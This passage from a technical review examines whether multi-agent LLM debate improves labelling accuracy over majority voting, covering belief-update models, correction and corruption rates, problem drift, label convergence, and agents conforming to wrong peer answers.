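Two other baselines help in judging the size of the gain. On the test set, a single pass of a different model, Qwen-3.5 122B, scored 80.0, against 84.7 for the full system. MAGPIE, a much smaller classifier trained on labelled examples, had a macro F1 of 84.1, against 83.4 for the full system. The system's main advantage is that it comes this close to MAGPIE with no training examples. It is unclear whether it needs the debate module to do so. Baba and Chudziak did run a comparable control, which matched most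 of the apparent gain from their debate.

### How far the results carry over

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by the standards of late 2026. The MMLU-Pro test, *The Cost of Consensus* and the two main experiments by Choi and colleagues all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Small models make more mistakes for debate to correct, but they may also be worse at telling a good argument from a bad one.

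The few tests on larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, Choi and colleagues found that the vote and the best debate scored within half a point of each other on school mathematics and equally on choosing how a passage continues. With GPT-4, the vote and the debates were within about two points of each other on all four tasks they tried. The PACE audit includes a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, some of whose tests used GPT-5. That study found that multi-agent systems scored 4.1 points lower on average than a vote among samples, but its baseline took the best of several results, which favours the vote. Another study in the audit, by Kim and colleagues, found that the benefit of adding agents on tool-using tasks levelled off once a single agent was right about 45% of the time.

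One result, however, hints that debate can be more accurate than a vote. Llama-4-Scout, the largest model that Ferreira and colleagues tested, scored 87% in debates with varied personas and 83% in a vote on academic questions, and 91% and 89% on commonsense ones. Each set had 100 questions, so the differences are four answers and two, and the researchers call the result an anecdote.

None of these experiments uses a current leading model to compare debate with a vote at the same cost on a contested labelling task, such as deciding whether a post is hateful. The older benchmarks can't settle the question for strong models, which have little room to improve on school mathematics. The cost formula and the cheapest check still apply to models of any size. A team that already runs debates can save the round 1 labels, count them as votes and compare the result with the final labels on a few hundred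 items that people have labelled. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, this takes no additional model calls.

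## Why can discussion leave accuracy unchanged, and what lets it help?

The 68% accuracy of a vote among five independent agents, each right 60% of the time on a two-way label, is the chance that three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four agents are right. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows if the correct label is the single most probable answer. With more than two labels, its probability doesn't have to exceed one half. With two labels and a 60–40 split, though, their guarantee applies only to panels of more than 50 agents.

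All of this depends on independent errors. Suppose that on half of the claims the five agents all repeat a single draw, and on the other half they answer independently. The vote is then right (0.600 + 0.683) / 2 = 64.1% of the time, so half of the gain has gone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a standard formula for this loss. If the errors of any two of K agents have correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

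K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Here ρ is 0.5, so five agents are worth 1.7.

The formula is exact for averages but gives only a rough estimate for votes, and copies of one model can do worse than that estimate. If every copy is right 90% of the time on half of the claims and 30% of the time on the other half, each averages 60%. A majority vote among five copies is then right on 99% of the easy claims and 16% of the hard ones, or 57.7% overall, which is worse than asking one agent. Voting can't correct a misreading that most of the agents share, but discussion might if one agent sees the mistake and the others accept the correction.

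### A model in which discussion changes nothing

Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each label. For example, an agent might put weight 3 on the correct label and 2 on the wrong one. To answer, it draws a pair of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities) with those weights, then draws a label using those probabilities. On average, its chance of giving the correct label is that label's share of the total weight, 3/5.

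Between rounds, the agent reads the panel's answers, including its own last one, and adds 1 to a label's weight for each answer that chose it. This is the standard Bayesian update for a belief of this form. If all five agents start at (3, 2), the agent can expect three correct answers and two wrong ones. Its expected weights become (6, 4), so its expected belief in the correct label is still 0.6. In a particular debate, five correct answers would raise the belief to 8/10 and five wrong ones would lower it to 3/10, but the average over all possible debates stays at 0.6.

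For the general proof, let a be the weight on the correct label, A the total weight, p = a/A the belief, and m the number of answers the agent reads.

1. If those answers are correct with average probability p, the expected number of correct ones is mp.
2. The total weight rises to A + m whatever the answers are.
3. The expected new belief is therefore (a + mp) / (A + m).
4. Since a = pA, this equals p(A + m) / (A + m), which is p.

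Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The proof depends on step 1, which requires the agents being read to have the same average belief as the reader. This is true of identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail in a ring, where neighbours' beliefs diverge, and in a panel of unequal agents. If the panel's average belief is 0.6, the expected belief of a stronger agent that starts at (4, 1) falls from 0.8 to 0.7, while that of a weaker agent that starts at (2, 3) rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Choi and colleagues show that the panel's combined belief still stays constant on average if every agent reads every other and all start with the same total weight.

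The accuracy of the vote can change even when the agents' expected belief does not. After one exchange, the five agents in the example all hold the same updated belief, which lies between 0.3 and 0.8, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Averaged over the possible outcomes, a vote at this point is right 66.7% of the time, down from 68.3% before the exchange. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that in a simpler model, where agents sometimes copy a randomly chosen peer, the panel ends up unanimous, and the chance that it is unanimously right equals the accuracy of one agent, here 60%. Discussion can therefore remove the whole benefit of voting without changing each agent's expected accuracy.

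### How well the model fits

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds of debate and described it as essentially flat. That fits the Qwen agents on four tasks, including commonsense questions and preference labels, where accuracy moved by about a point or less. But the same agents' accuracy fell by 4.5 points on school mathematics, 4.6 on arithmetic and 8.9 on formal logic, where debate seems to have done steady harm.

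The published series also appears to start after the first exchange. A Qwen agent working alone got 81.4% of the sums right, but the arithmetic series begins at 54.0%. On the five tasks with fixed options, the lone agent's accuracy differed from the start of the series by less than two points. The model therefore describes most of the label-like tasks reasonably well but mathematics badly.

Its most doubtful assumption is that agents count labels and ignore the quality of the reasons. Agent A in the Everest panel read three answers of "supported" and two of "refuted", so under this assumption it should have become more confident in "supported". Instead, it switched because of the dissenters' argument.

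Choi and colleagues then changed the rules to favour correct answers. In the "oracle" version, an agent that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This requires the answer key, so two practical versions use the majority answer instead. A "conformist" keeps its answer if it matched the last round's majority. A "follower" adopts the majority's answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise generates a new answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after five exchanges.

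| Procedure | Average over seven tasks | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.8% | 50.7% |
| Conformist | 75.2% | 49.7% |
| Follower | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| Oracle | 82.9% | 59.7% |
| Vote with no discussion | 76.9% | 48.7% |

The two practical rules are more accurate than plain debate but less accurate than the vote. Most of their gain comes from arithmetic, and they help mainly by keeping the panel from abandoning a correct first majority.

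The oracle result is less impressive than it looks because locking in correct answers preserves even those reached by chance. With two possible labels, an agent guessing at random each round would have a 98% chance of picking the right one at least once by the end of five exchanges. The locked panel reached only 59.7% on preference labels, so agents that were wrong seem to have rarely tried the other label.

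### Do agents weigh reasons?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the counting assumption more directly in *When Debate Helps*. They took saved debates in which at least one agent had started with the right answer and at least one with a wrong answer, 50 for each of two small models on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. They showed an agent a peer's reasoning with the answer and every mention of the options removed, so an agent that only counted labels would have had nothing to count. Correct and incorrect reasoning had the same length.

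The agents did respond to the content. In all four combinations of model and question set, the agent's odds for the correct answer were, on geometric average, at least seven times higher after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning. Correct reasoning also helped more than incorrect reasoning hurt. The martingale model leaves out this asymmetry, which could make a debate tend towards the correct answer.

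It is less clear how often such a shift changes the label. In another test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, but these messages named the answer, and no peer argued for a different one. When the messages did not name the answer, accuracy was 31.5%, so the gain may have come as much from the model deferring to its peers as from weighing their arguments.

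The ability to use reasons may also depend on the language model. In plain debates, Zhao and colleagues found no gain over the initial vote with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the neutral model may describe older and weaker language models better than recent ones.

### When every agent has the same evidence

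Even an agent that weighs reasons perfectly can learn from a message only what it didn't already know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into a proposition. Let Y be the correct label, X the material that every agent receives, and X₁, …, X_K the material that only agent 1, …, K receives. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The proposition is that

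if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X) = 0, then I(Y; H | X) = 0,

where H is the full transcript of the debate and the bar means "given what X already reveals". The agents write the transcript from their material and from random draws that have nothing to do with the label. Processing material in this way can't add information about the label that the material lacked. If five agents read the same post and the same policy, a perfect reader of both would gain nothing from the transcript.

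The condition applies to the private material as a whole because some evidence is useful only in combination. Suppose three agents each see a different toss of a fair coin, and the label is "odd" or "even" according to the total number of heads. Knowing one or two of the tosses leaves the label at 50–50, but knowing all three determines it. Someone who checked the agents' evidence only singly or in pairs would wrongly conclude that they had nothing useful to share.

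A language model, however, may fail to use a fact that it has, as A, B and C did when they overlooked the equatorial bulge. More computation can help such a model even without new evidence, and both discussion and voting over more samples are ways to use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says explicitly that the proposition doesn't rank these two methods. The proposition also assumes a closed world, with no search engine, program or other outside check to bring in facts during the debate.

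### When each agent has part of the evidence

Debate should help most when the evidence is split among agents, because a vote without discussion can't combine it. To test this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a synthetic version of the Hidden Profile task, which psychologists have long used to study human groups. Each item has four candidates scored on ten equally weighted criteria. All five agents see the four criteria that favour a decoy, but each sees only two of the six that favour the right candidate. An agent that reads its own share correctly will therefore choose the decoy, even though the complete scores favour the right candidate.

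Llama 3.1 8B worked through 200 items. One condition again used placebo messages, borrowed from other items.

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote among 5 agents, evidence split | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 answers, evidence split | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate, evidence split | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate, evidence split | 24.8% | 34,819 |
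| Random guess | 25.0% | n/a |

The debate beat the 30-answer vote by 17 points using nearly the same amount of compute, but it still did worse than a random guess. The vote did so badly because the split evidence reliably misled its members. Without these two caveats, the result would be one of the clearest wins for debate over voting.

The transcripts help explain the failure. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of items. Full disclosure required five agents to mention two criteria each, and if each of those ten disclosures happened independently with probability 0.62, all ten would happen less than 1% of the time. Agents also named the decoy in 79% of first answers, and agreement kept them from changing it. An agent whose four peers also chose the decoy abandoned it 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time in the placebo. The placebo's irrelevant messages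 led agents to drop the wrong answer, but they then did about as well as guessing.

The placebo is a flawed control. It used 48% more tokens than the debate, and the same four candidate names appear in every item, so the borrowed messages still had some meaning for the reader. Its lead of 6.5 points could also be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the debate's advantage runs from −14.9 to +1.3 points.

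In a small test with DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, a single agent with all the evidence was right on all 50 items, while a debate with the evidence split among agents was right on none. About 94% of the text was private reasoning that the other agents couldn't read, and a stronger reasoner doesn't help much if the other agents can't see its evidence.

For labelling, this favours giving each agent all of the available evidence from the start when it fits in the prompt. When the Llama agents received the complete evidence only after round 1, the debate reached 81.5%, well below the single agent that had it from the beginning. Splitting the evidence makes more sense when no agent can hold all of it, or when agents find different material with different search tools.

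### Corrections and corruptions

Whatever the agents read, an exchange changes their average accuracy only by making some wrong agents right and some right agents wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a threshold from the rates at which these two changes happen. Suppose an exchange corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. If 60 of 100 agents start out right, 12 of the 40 wrong agents become right and 6 of the 60 right ones become wrong, so accuracy rises to 66%. If 90 start out right, 3 become right and 9 become wrong, so accuracy falls to 84%.

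With correction rate c and corruption rate d, the expected change from accuracy p is (1 − p)c − pd. It is zero at

p* = c / (c + d) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Debate raises accuracy that starts below 75% and lowers accuracy that starts above it, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as a right one. On easy tasks, more agents start out right, so more can switch to a wrong answer. If agents keep changing answers at the same rates, each further round brings accuracy closer to 75% from either side. Starting from 60%, accuracy rises to 66.0%, 69.6% and 71.8% over three rounds.

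The threshold applies to individual agents, and a majority vote can become less accurate even when each agent becomes more accurate. Before the exchange, a vote among five independent agents that are each 60% accurate is 68.3% accurate. If the exchange raises each agent's accuracy to 66% but leaves them unanimous, the vote is only 66% accurate.

Constant rates are also a strong assumption, since an agent probably switches more readily when more of its peers disagree. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers two alternatives. If an agent's rate of switching is proportional to the share of peers with the other answer, the threshold disappears. Accuracy then rises from any starting point when agents switch more readily to right answers than to wrong ones, and stays constant when they switch equally readily to both. If the rate grows with the square of that share, debate strengthens the side that is already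 ahead. When agents switch equally readily in both directions, a panel above 50% accuracy improves and one below 50% gets worse, so debate harms the weaker panel in this case. To predict how debate will affect accuracy on its own task, a team needs to know how switching varies with the number of disagreeing peers, which a single pair of rates doesn't show.

Raw counts of changed labels don't by themselves show persuasion, because agents also change labels by chance. If agents ignore one another and answer afresh, with a 75% chance of being right each time, then 75% of the wrong agents are "corrected" and 25% of the right ones are "corrupted". The formula then gives a threshold of 75%, which is the panel's existing accuracy. Measuring influence therefore requires a control group of agents that answer again without reading their peers' answers.

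### What a gain over voting requires

Zhao and colleagues do the same bookkeeping for the whole panel instead of single agents. They define recoverable headroom as the share of items on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer. The Everest claim in round 1 is such an item. The gain over the initial vote is then

H × R + M × S − V × L.

H is the headroom, and R is the share of it that the debate recovers. M is the share of items that every agent got wrong, and S is the share of those items that the debate still solves. V is the accuracy of the vote, and L is the share of the vote's correct answers that the debate loses.

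In one of their tests, four agents answered 300 questions in five subjects. The initial vote was right on 217. At least one agent had the right answer on 35 of the questions the vote got wrong, and debate corrected 16 of these. It also corrected 2 questions that all four agents had missed, but changed 6 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain was 12 questions, or 4 percentage points.

Losing even a small share of correct votes can offset the gains from debate, because correct votes are so common. Averaged over five question sets, ordinary debate recovered 53% of the 7.4-point headroom but lost 5% of the correct answers from a vote that was 75.7% accurate. These averages imply that it recovered roughly 3.9 points and lost 3.8. If so, most of the net gain came from questions that no agent had answered correctly at the start, which is hard to explain if agents only count labels.

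The room for improvement also shrinks as agents come to agree. Across four kinds of panel, the share of unanimous questions rose from 66% before discussion to 96% after five exchanges, while the share with at least one correct agent fell from 84.0% to 79.3%. Zhao and colleagues applied the same final procedure, a vote with a judge to break ties, to the answers saved from each round. Accuracy rose from 76.5% before discussion to 78.3% after two exchanges and 78.5% after three, then fell slightly. Discussion itself therefore added about two points, nearly all of them in the first two exchanges.

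It is less certain whether debate beats a vote that uses the same compute. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% and a vote among 20 samples averaged 71.6%, but 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from 60 questions on moral scenarios. With OLMo-3-7B, debate's lead was smaller, at 1.9 points. The comparison matched the number of model calls but didn't account for the extra text the debaters read.

One way to give debate more room to improve accuracy is to choose agents that solve different items. Zhao and colleagues made hundreds of slightly different agents by adding small random changes to one model's weights. They then built a panel by repeatedly adding the agent that solved the most practice questions the agents already chosen had missed. On 300 new mathematics questions, at least one member of this panel was right on 283, against 278 for the four most accurate agents. Over five repeated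 runs, this method improved on ordinary debate by an average of 1.5 points for Qwen and 2.0 for OLMo. A variant that uses agreement among agents instead of an answer key gained about one point on each model.

These agents are still variants of a single model. Different models should have less correlated errors, but that alone may not make voting much more accurate. In an exploratory test on 250 exam questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that pairing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation by 0.175 but improved the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 of a point. Mixing models improved voting more in Ferreira and colleagues' tests.

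Disagreement also helps only if a correct minority answer survives the debate. Choi and colleagues cite *Multi-LLM Debate* by Estornell and Liu (2024), who found that debates often settle on the majority's view even when it is a common misconception. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of OLMo on competition mathematics, the panels could have gained between 3.3 and 6.3 points by picking out right answers their agents had already given, yet every panel finished slightly below the accuracy of its initial vote.

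An outside check can help separate corrections from corruptions. Suppose a program reviews each change of label and approves 90% of the corrections and 20% of the corruptions. The correction rate falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and the corruption rate from 0.10 to 0.02, so the starting accuracy above which debate does harm rises from 75% to 93%. Debate would then help a panel that starts at 90% instead of harming it. Evidence that this works in practice is thin. In a test of 80 programming items with split evidence and a checker, debate scored 8.7 points above the placebo, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to +18.8. A fair comparison must also give the vote the same checker, since it can discard bad samples as easily as bad revisions.

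Labelling tasks differ in how much a program can check. It can confirm that a quotation appears in a post, that one date falls before another, or that a sum is right. A panel deciding whether a post is hateful has no such check, so it depends on its agents recognising the better argument.

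## How do agents drift off the task or talk one another into errors?

Suppose five agents must label the post "Anyone who parks across two spaces should be towed into the sea" as "threat" or "no threat". The moderation policy defines a threat as a stated intention to hurt someone, so the correct label is "no threat". The discussion can drift in three ways.

| Kind of drift | Example | How to measure it |
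|---|---|---|
| Leaving the question | The agents end up arguing about whether double parking is illegal | Compare the messages with the text of the task, or ask human raters |
| Sliding meaning | "Threat" starts as an intention to hurt someone and comes to cover any violent joke | Compare the wording of labels between rounds, or have agents relabel reference items |
| Abandoning a correct label | Two agents answer "no threat", then switch because the other three answered "threat" | Count changes from right to wrong against an answer key |

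Each kind of failure can occur without the others. The agents may drift into discussing parking law and still return the right label. They may also return the wrong label without ever leaving the subject.

### Debates that end worse than they began

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied debates that continue long after the agents first agree. Three Llama 3.1 70B agents with different expert personas discussed each item for seven rounds and voted on a solution after each round. In 99% of cases, they first agreed within two rounds.

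The researchers score each round's solution from 0 to 1 against the known answer. A measure called FOCUS is the change in that score from one round to the next:

FOCUS(r) = score(r) − score(r − 1).

A debate has "problem drift" if these changes add up to less than zero over a run of rounds, meaning the last score is lower than the first. It recovers if its score later returns to the earlier level.

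Problem drift means any loss of quality, whether or not the agents strayed from the task. Becker and colleagues also measured distance from the task directly, by comparing numerical representations of the messages and the task description. This distance was almost unrelated to problem drift, with a correlation of 0.02.

| Task | Better after seven rounds than after one | Worse | Share of drifting debates that recovered |
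|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 26.5% | 69.5% | 19.8% |
| Summary | 37.9% | 54.1% | 19.0% |
| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% | 8.5% |
| Following instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% | 44.7% |
| Strategy questions | 3.7% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| Filling in a missing word | 6.8% | 8.6% | 39.4% |
| Algebra | 3.8% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0% | 8.7% | 25.9% |
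| Moral judgments | 5.7% | 8.2% | 45.4% |

On each of the ten tasks, more debates got worse than got better. The share of debates that drifted at some point was 75% to 89% on the three writing tasks, 21% on instruction following and 7% to 16% on the six multiple-choice tasks.

The rates for writing tasks exaggerate the harm because they count any fall in score. In one debate, the agents translated a German sentence as "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending", then spent a round changing "statement" to "assertion" and "arrogant" to "presumptuous". The new translation was still reasonable, but its score for overlap with the reference translation fell from 56.6 to 0. On multiple-choice tasks, which are closer to labelling, a fall means a right answer became a wrong one. The net loss was 2.5 percentage points on moral judgments and 4.65 on MMLU-Pro.

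Eight human raters examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates and could mark several problems in each. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43. Only 35 excerpts showed agents going off topic or failing to follow the task. Gaps in knowledge, including invented facts, and errors of logic appeared in 28 excerpts each. The raters found no problem in 29. It is uncertain whether these problems cause drift, because the raters saw no debates whose score had not dropped, and agents may repeat themselves just as often in debates that end well.

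Detecting drift without an answer key proved difficult. DRIFTJudge, a model that compares the solutions from consecutive rounds, caught 57% of drifting rounds on MMLU-Pro and correctly passed 92% of the rest, but only 15% of the rounds it flagged had drifted. These rates imply that about 24 rounds in 1,000 drifted, and that the judge would flag 14 of them along with 78 that had not drifted. Its overall accuracy was 91%, lower than the roughly 98% a detector would have scored by never flagging anything.

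Becker and colleagues tried two ways to repair drift. One reruns the round in which the answer got worse, and the other, DRIFTPolicy, adds a fourth agent that gives feedback on the discussion. When they used the answer key to choose which rounds to repair, the number of drifting debates out of 373, averaged over three runs, fell from 49.0 to 35.7 with reruns and to 39.7 with feedback. These reductions of 27% and 19% are below the paper's headline figure of 31%, which its conclusion attributes to weaker agents.

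When DRIFTJudge chose the rounds to rerun instead, the reruns cut the seven-round loss from 4.65 points to 2.59. For agents using the smaller Qwen2-7B, feedback cut the loss from 3.66 points to 0.08. Even the repaired debates ended slightly below their first-round accuracy, so on average, stopping after one round would have used less computation and been no less accurate. Becker and colleagues rightly object that stopping there gives up the debates that improve, but in their own data, more debates got worse than improved on every task.

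### Labels that converge without an answer key

Shifts in meaning are easiest to see when agents write their own labels, as in qualitative coding. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) ran 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five different models wrote short thematic codes for 500 long online comments on which human annotators had disagreed strongly. Each model proposed a code, revised it over one to five rounds while reading one-sentence summaries of what the others had written, and then gave a final version.

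Parfenova and colleagues found that the models' wording converged during discussion. They measured this with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. With five models and the most formal prompt, the average overlap between final codes was 0.62 after one round of discussion and 0.72 after four. The models also used more words like "clearly" and fewer like "might" as the rounds went on, although nothing had shown their codes to be right.

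A second measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates the number of independent ways a set of codes varies in meaning. It fell from 7.7 to 0.4 with five models and from 7.9 to 0.6 with three, but barely changed with two. The direction is clear, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because a dimension below 1 makes little sense as a count of ways to vary. Several near-identical codes for the same comment could produce such a value.

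Convergence can improve a code or distort it, as two cases show. In one, the models began with "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes", "Gendered Representation in Mining Media" and similar codes, and all settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which keeps the shared idea and adds a useful detail. In the other, they began with codes that included "Criticizing Enabling Culture" and "Misguided Compassion", and all settled on "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". The final code dropped the criticism of enabling people and described a comment that calls compassion misguided as one about being tired of compassion. ROUGE-L rose in both cases, by 0.45 and 0.61, and Parfenova and colleagues could tell the improvement from the distortion only by reading the codes.

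When the labels are fixed in advance, a team can test for drift more directly by having the agents label a few items before and after a discussion. People should already have settled the labels for these items. If the agents call a harmless joke a threat only after the discussion, the meaning they give "threat" has changed.

### What agents say and what they answer

Agents can also change how they talk without changing their labels. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three recent models discuss 50 survey questions about political and social opinions. Before each reply, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position, or neither. It then wrote the reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and restated its own choice.

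The tone of the instructions strongly affected how much agents said they agreed. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these ratings mostly agreed with them, so the wording of the replies had changed too. But agents switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns in two-member debates, and 92% to 97% of final choices across all committees matched the initial ones.

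Many of these agents had little reason to switch, since they agreed with each other from the start. Qian therefore also ran a version that privately instructed one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. The share of recipients who reported leaning towards disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, while the share who changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did become less attached to its reasons. After the forced objection, its rating of its own earlier statement fell from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but it remained nearly certain of its chosen option.

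Outright concessions were the exception. When an agent strongly agreed with a message that had argued against it, it switched options in 55% to 100% of cases, although each type of committee had at most 20 such cases. A transcript's tone, whether agreeable or heated, is therefore poor evidence of whether any agent changed its label or whether the panel is divided. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the agents were right to keep their positions.

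### Deferring to other agents

Conformity means changing an answer to match the group. Sycophancy usually refers to models that flatter or agree with their users, but Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, extend the term to agents that put harmony with one another ahead of their task. They measure the damage with the disagreement collapse rate, which is how often a debate fails to end with every agent right when the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right.

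On commonsense questions, the collapse rate was 86% for pairs of Llama 3.3 70B agents and 49% for groups of three. The measure is strict because it counts a group of three as collapsed even if only one agent ends with a wrong answer and the majority vote is correct.

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and score each agent for sycophancy. Agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (correlation 0.90). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping a correct answer for a peer's wrong one tends to raise both the sycophancy score and the rate of abandoned correct answers.

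A better test varies how agreeable the agents are. With prompts at eight levels, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker", the accuracy of a pair of Qwen agents ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%, and was lowest when both were peacemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two types, but when Qwen was paired with Llama on the same questions, two troublemakers did best, at 82.1%, against 81.0% without such prompts. That was the best of 81 combinations, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

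Wynn and colleagues tested how differences in agents' ability affect debate. They formed ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (listed from most to least accurate) and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two exchanges. Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten teams on commonsense questions, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It lowered the accuracy of seven teams on academic questions and four on school mathematics. Many of the differences are small relative to their standard errors of about two points.

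| Team | Academic questions, vote before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| One of each | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 40.0% | 28.0% |

The largest losses came in teams that combined Llama and Mistral without GPT. The team with one of each model improved by 5.6 points but still scored 19 points below GPT-4o-mini alone, which scored 82.6%. Someone who knows which model is strongest would do better to use it alone.

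Across these debates, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried telling agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases the number rose.

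Stronger models also often stick with a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents puzzles in which they had to work out which characters always tell the truth, which always lie and which may do either. Agents that began a round in a correct majority stayed correct over 97% of the time, but those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and as little as 3.6% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

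Social pressure accounts for only part of this difference, because wrong majorities form mostly on hard puzzles, where an agent working alone might also fail to find its mistake.

Wu and colleagues then estimated which features of a team predicted its final accuracy. The strongest predictor was the share of characters identified correctly at the start. A team that started 10 points higher finished about 6 points higher, other things being equal. Early disagreement with no clear majority added 8.5 points, and each extra agent added 6.6. A second pass through the puzzle, the order of discussion and showing agents one another's confidence had no significant effect. The result for team size is doubtful, because they enlarged teams by adding the strongest agent.

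### What sets failed debates apart

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, from October 2026, classifies the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. The agents failed to recover from an earlier mistake in 94.9% of these debates and reached a faulty consensus or decision in 83.4%. The first figure means little by itself, because nearly any debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover from some mistake.

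Of the 500 successful debates used for comparison, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, and errors in using tools or evidence were almost equally common. The groups differed far more in how often agents kept to a wrong reading of the question (60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones) and how often they agreed too early (71% and 20%). Part of the gap in early agreement may be circular, because early agreement on a right answer is less likely to be judged premature. Errors of consensus became more common in round 2, when agents first see one another's answers.

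The same paper compares the majority answer before discussion with the final answer. Averaged over six datasets, debate corrected about a third of the majorities that were initially wrong and overturned about a tenth of those that were right. Some panels could use search or other tools, so not every correction can be attributed to discussion.

The pattern reversed on moral judgments, the task most like content moderation. Debates corrected 11% of wrong majorities but overturned 17% of right ones, and the share of items answered correctly fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. A minority of agents with the right answer persuaded the group on 1.9% of items and failed to on 28.8%.

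### Why agreement is weak evidence

If five agents choose independently between two labels and each is right 60% of the time, a label they all choose before any discussion is right 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 88% of the time. If discussion always makes them unanimous but leaves their accuracy at 60%, the label they agree on is right only 60% of the time, so their agreement is no reason to trust it more.

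Real panels fall between these cases. Becker's agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of debates, including debates on tasks they often got wrong. Stated confidence isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer either, since *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that it rises over a debate even when the answer is wrong. Agreement in round 1 is better evidence that the answer is correct, unless the agents share an error.

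### Telling correction from conformity

Defenders of debate can reply that good arguments should produce agreement. If two agents see that towing a car into the sea is a joke and explain why, the other three should switch. Wu and colleagues' puzzle results seem to support this, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of debate. Teams completely solved 17% of the smallest puzzles before debate and 69% after it. On puzzles with eight characters, the share rose from 3% to 36%. But the agents first answered for all the characters at once and then worked through them one at a time. An agent taking the same steps alone might also have improved, and the experiment didn't test this.

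In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 academic questions. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: after being told to reconsider, with nothing from its peers; after seeing its peers' answers; and after seeing both their answers and their reasons.

Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered them without peers, so many of the changes in a debate would have happened anyway. Of the 3,277 answers they kept, agents switched 960 (29.3%) to a peer's answer when they saw only what the others had chosen. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

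The agents were more selective than those totals suggest, because nearly half of the wrong agents had no correct peer to follow. To account for this, Hao and colleagues compared agents whose first answers had equal support from peers. When a correct peer was available, wrong agents adopted the right answer 33% of the time, while right agents adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. Conformity therefore did some good here, even though the agents exchanged no reasons.

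Another 487 answers changed only when agents could read their peers' reasoning, and these changes introduced more errors (166) than they corrected (146). In a separate test on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, it adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when a peer merely stated it and 87% when the peer gave a plausible false explanation. Two newer models adopted wrong answers less often, but false explanations raised their rates too, from 20% to 37% and from 23% to 54%.

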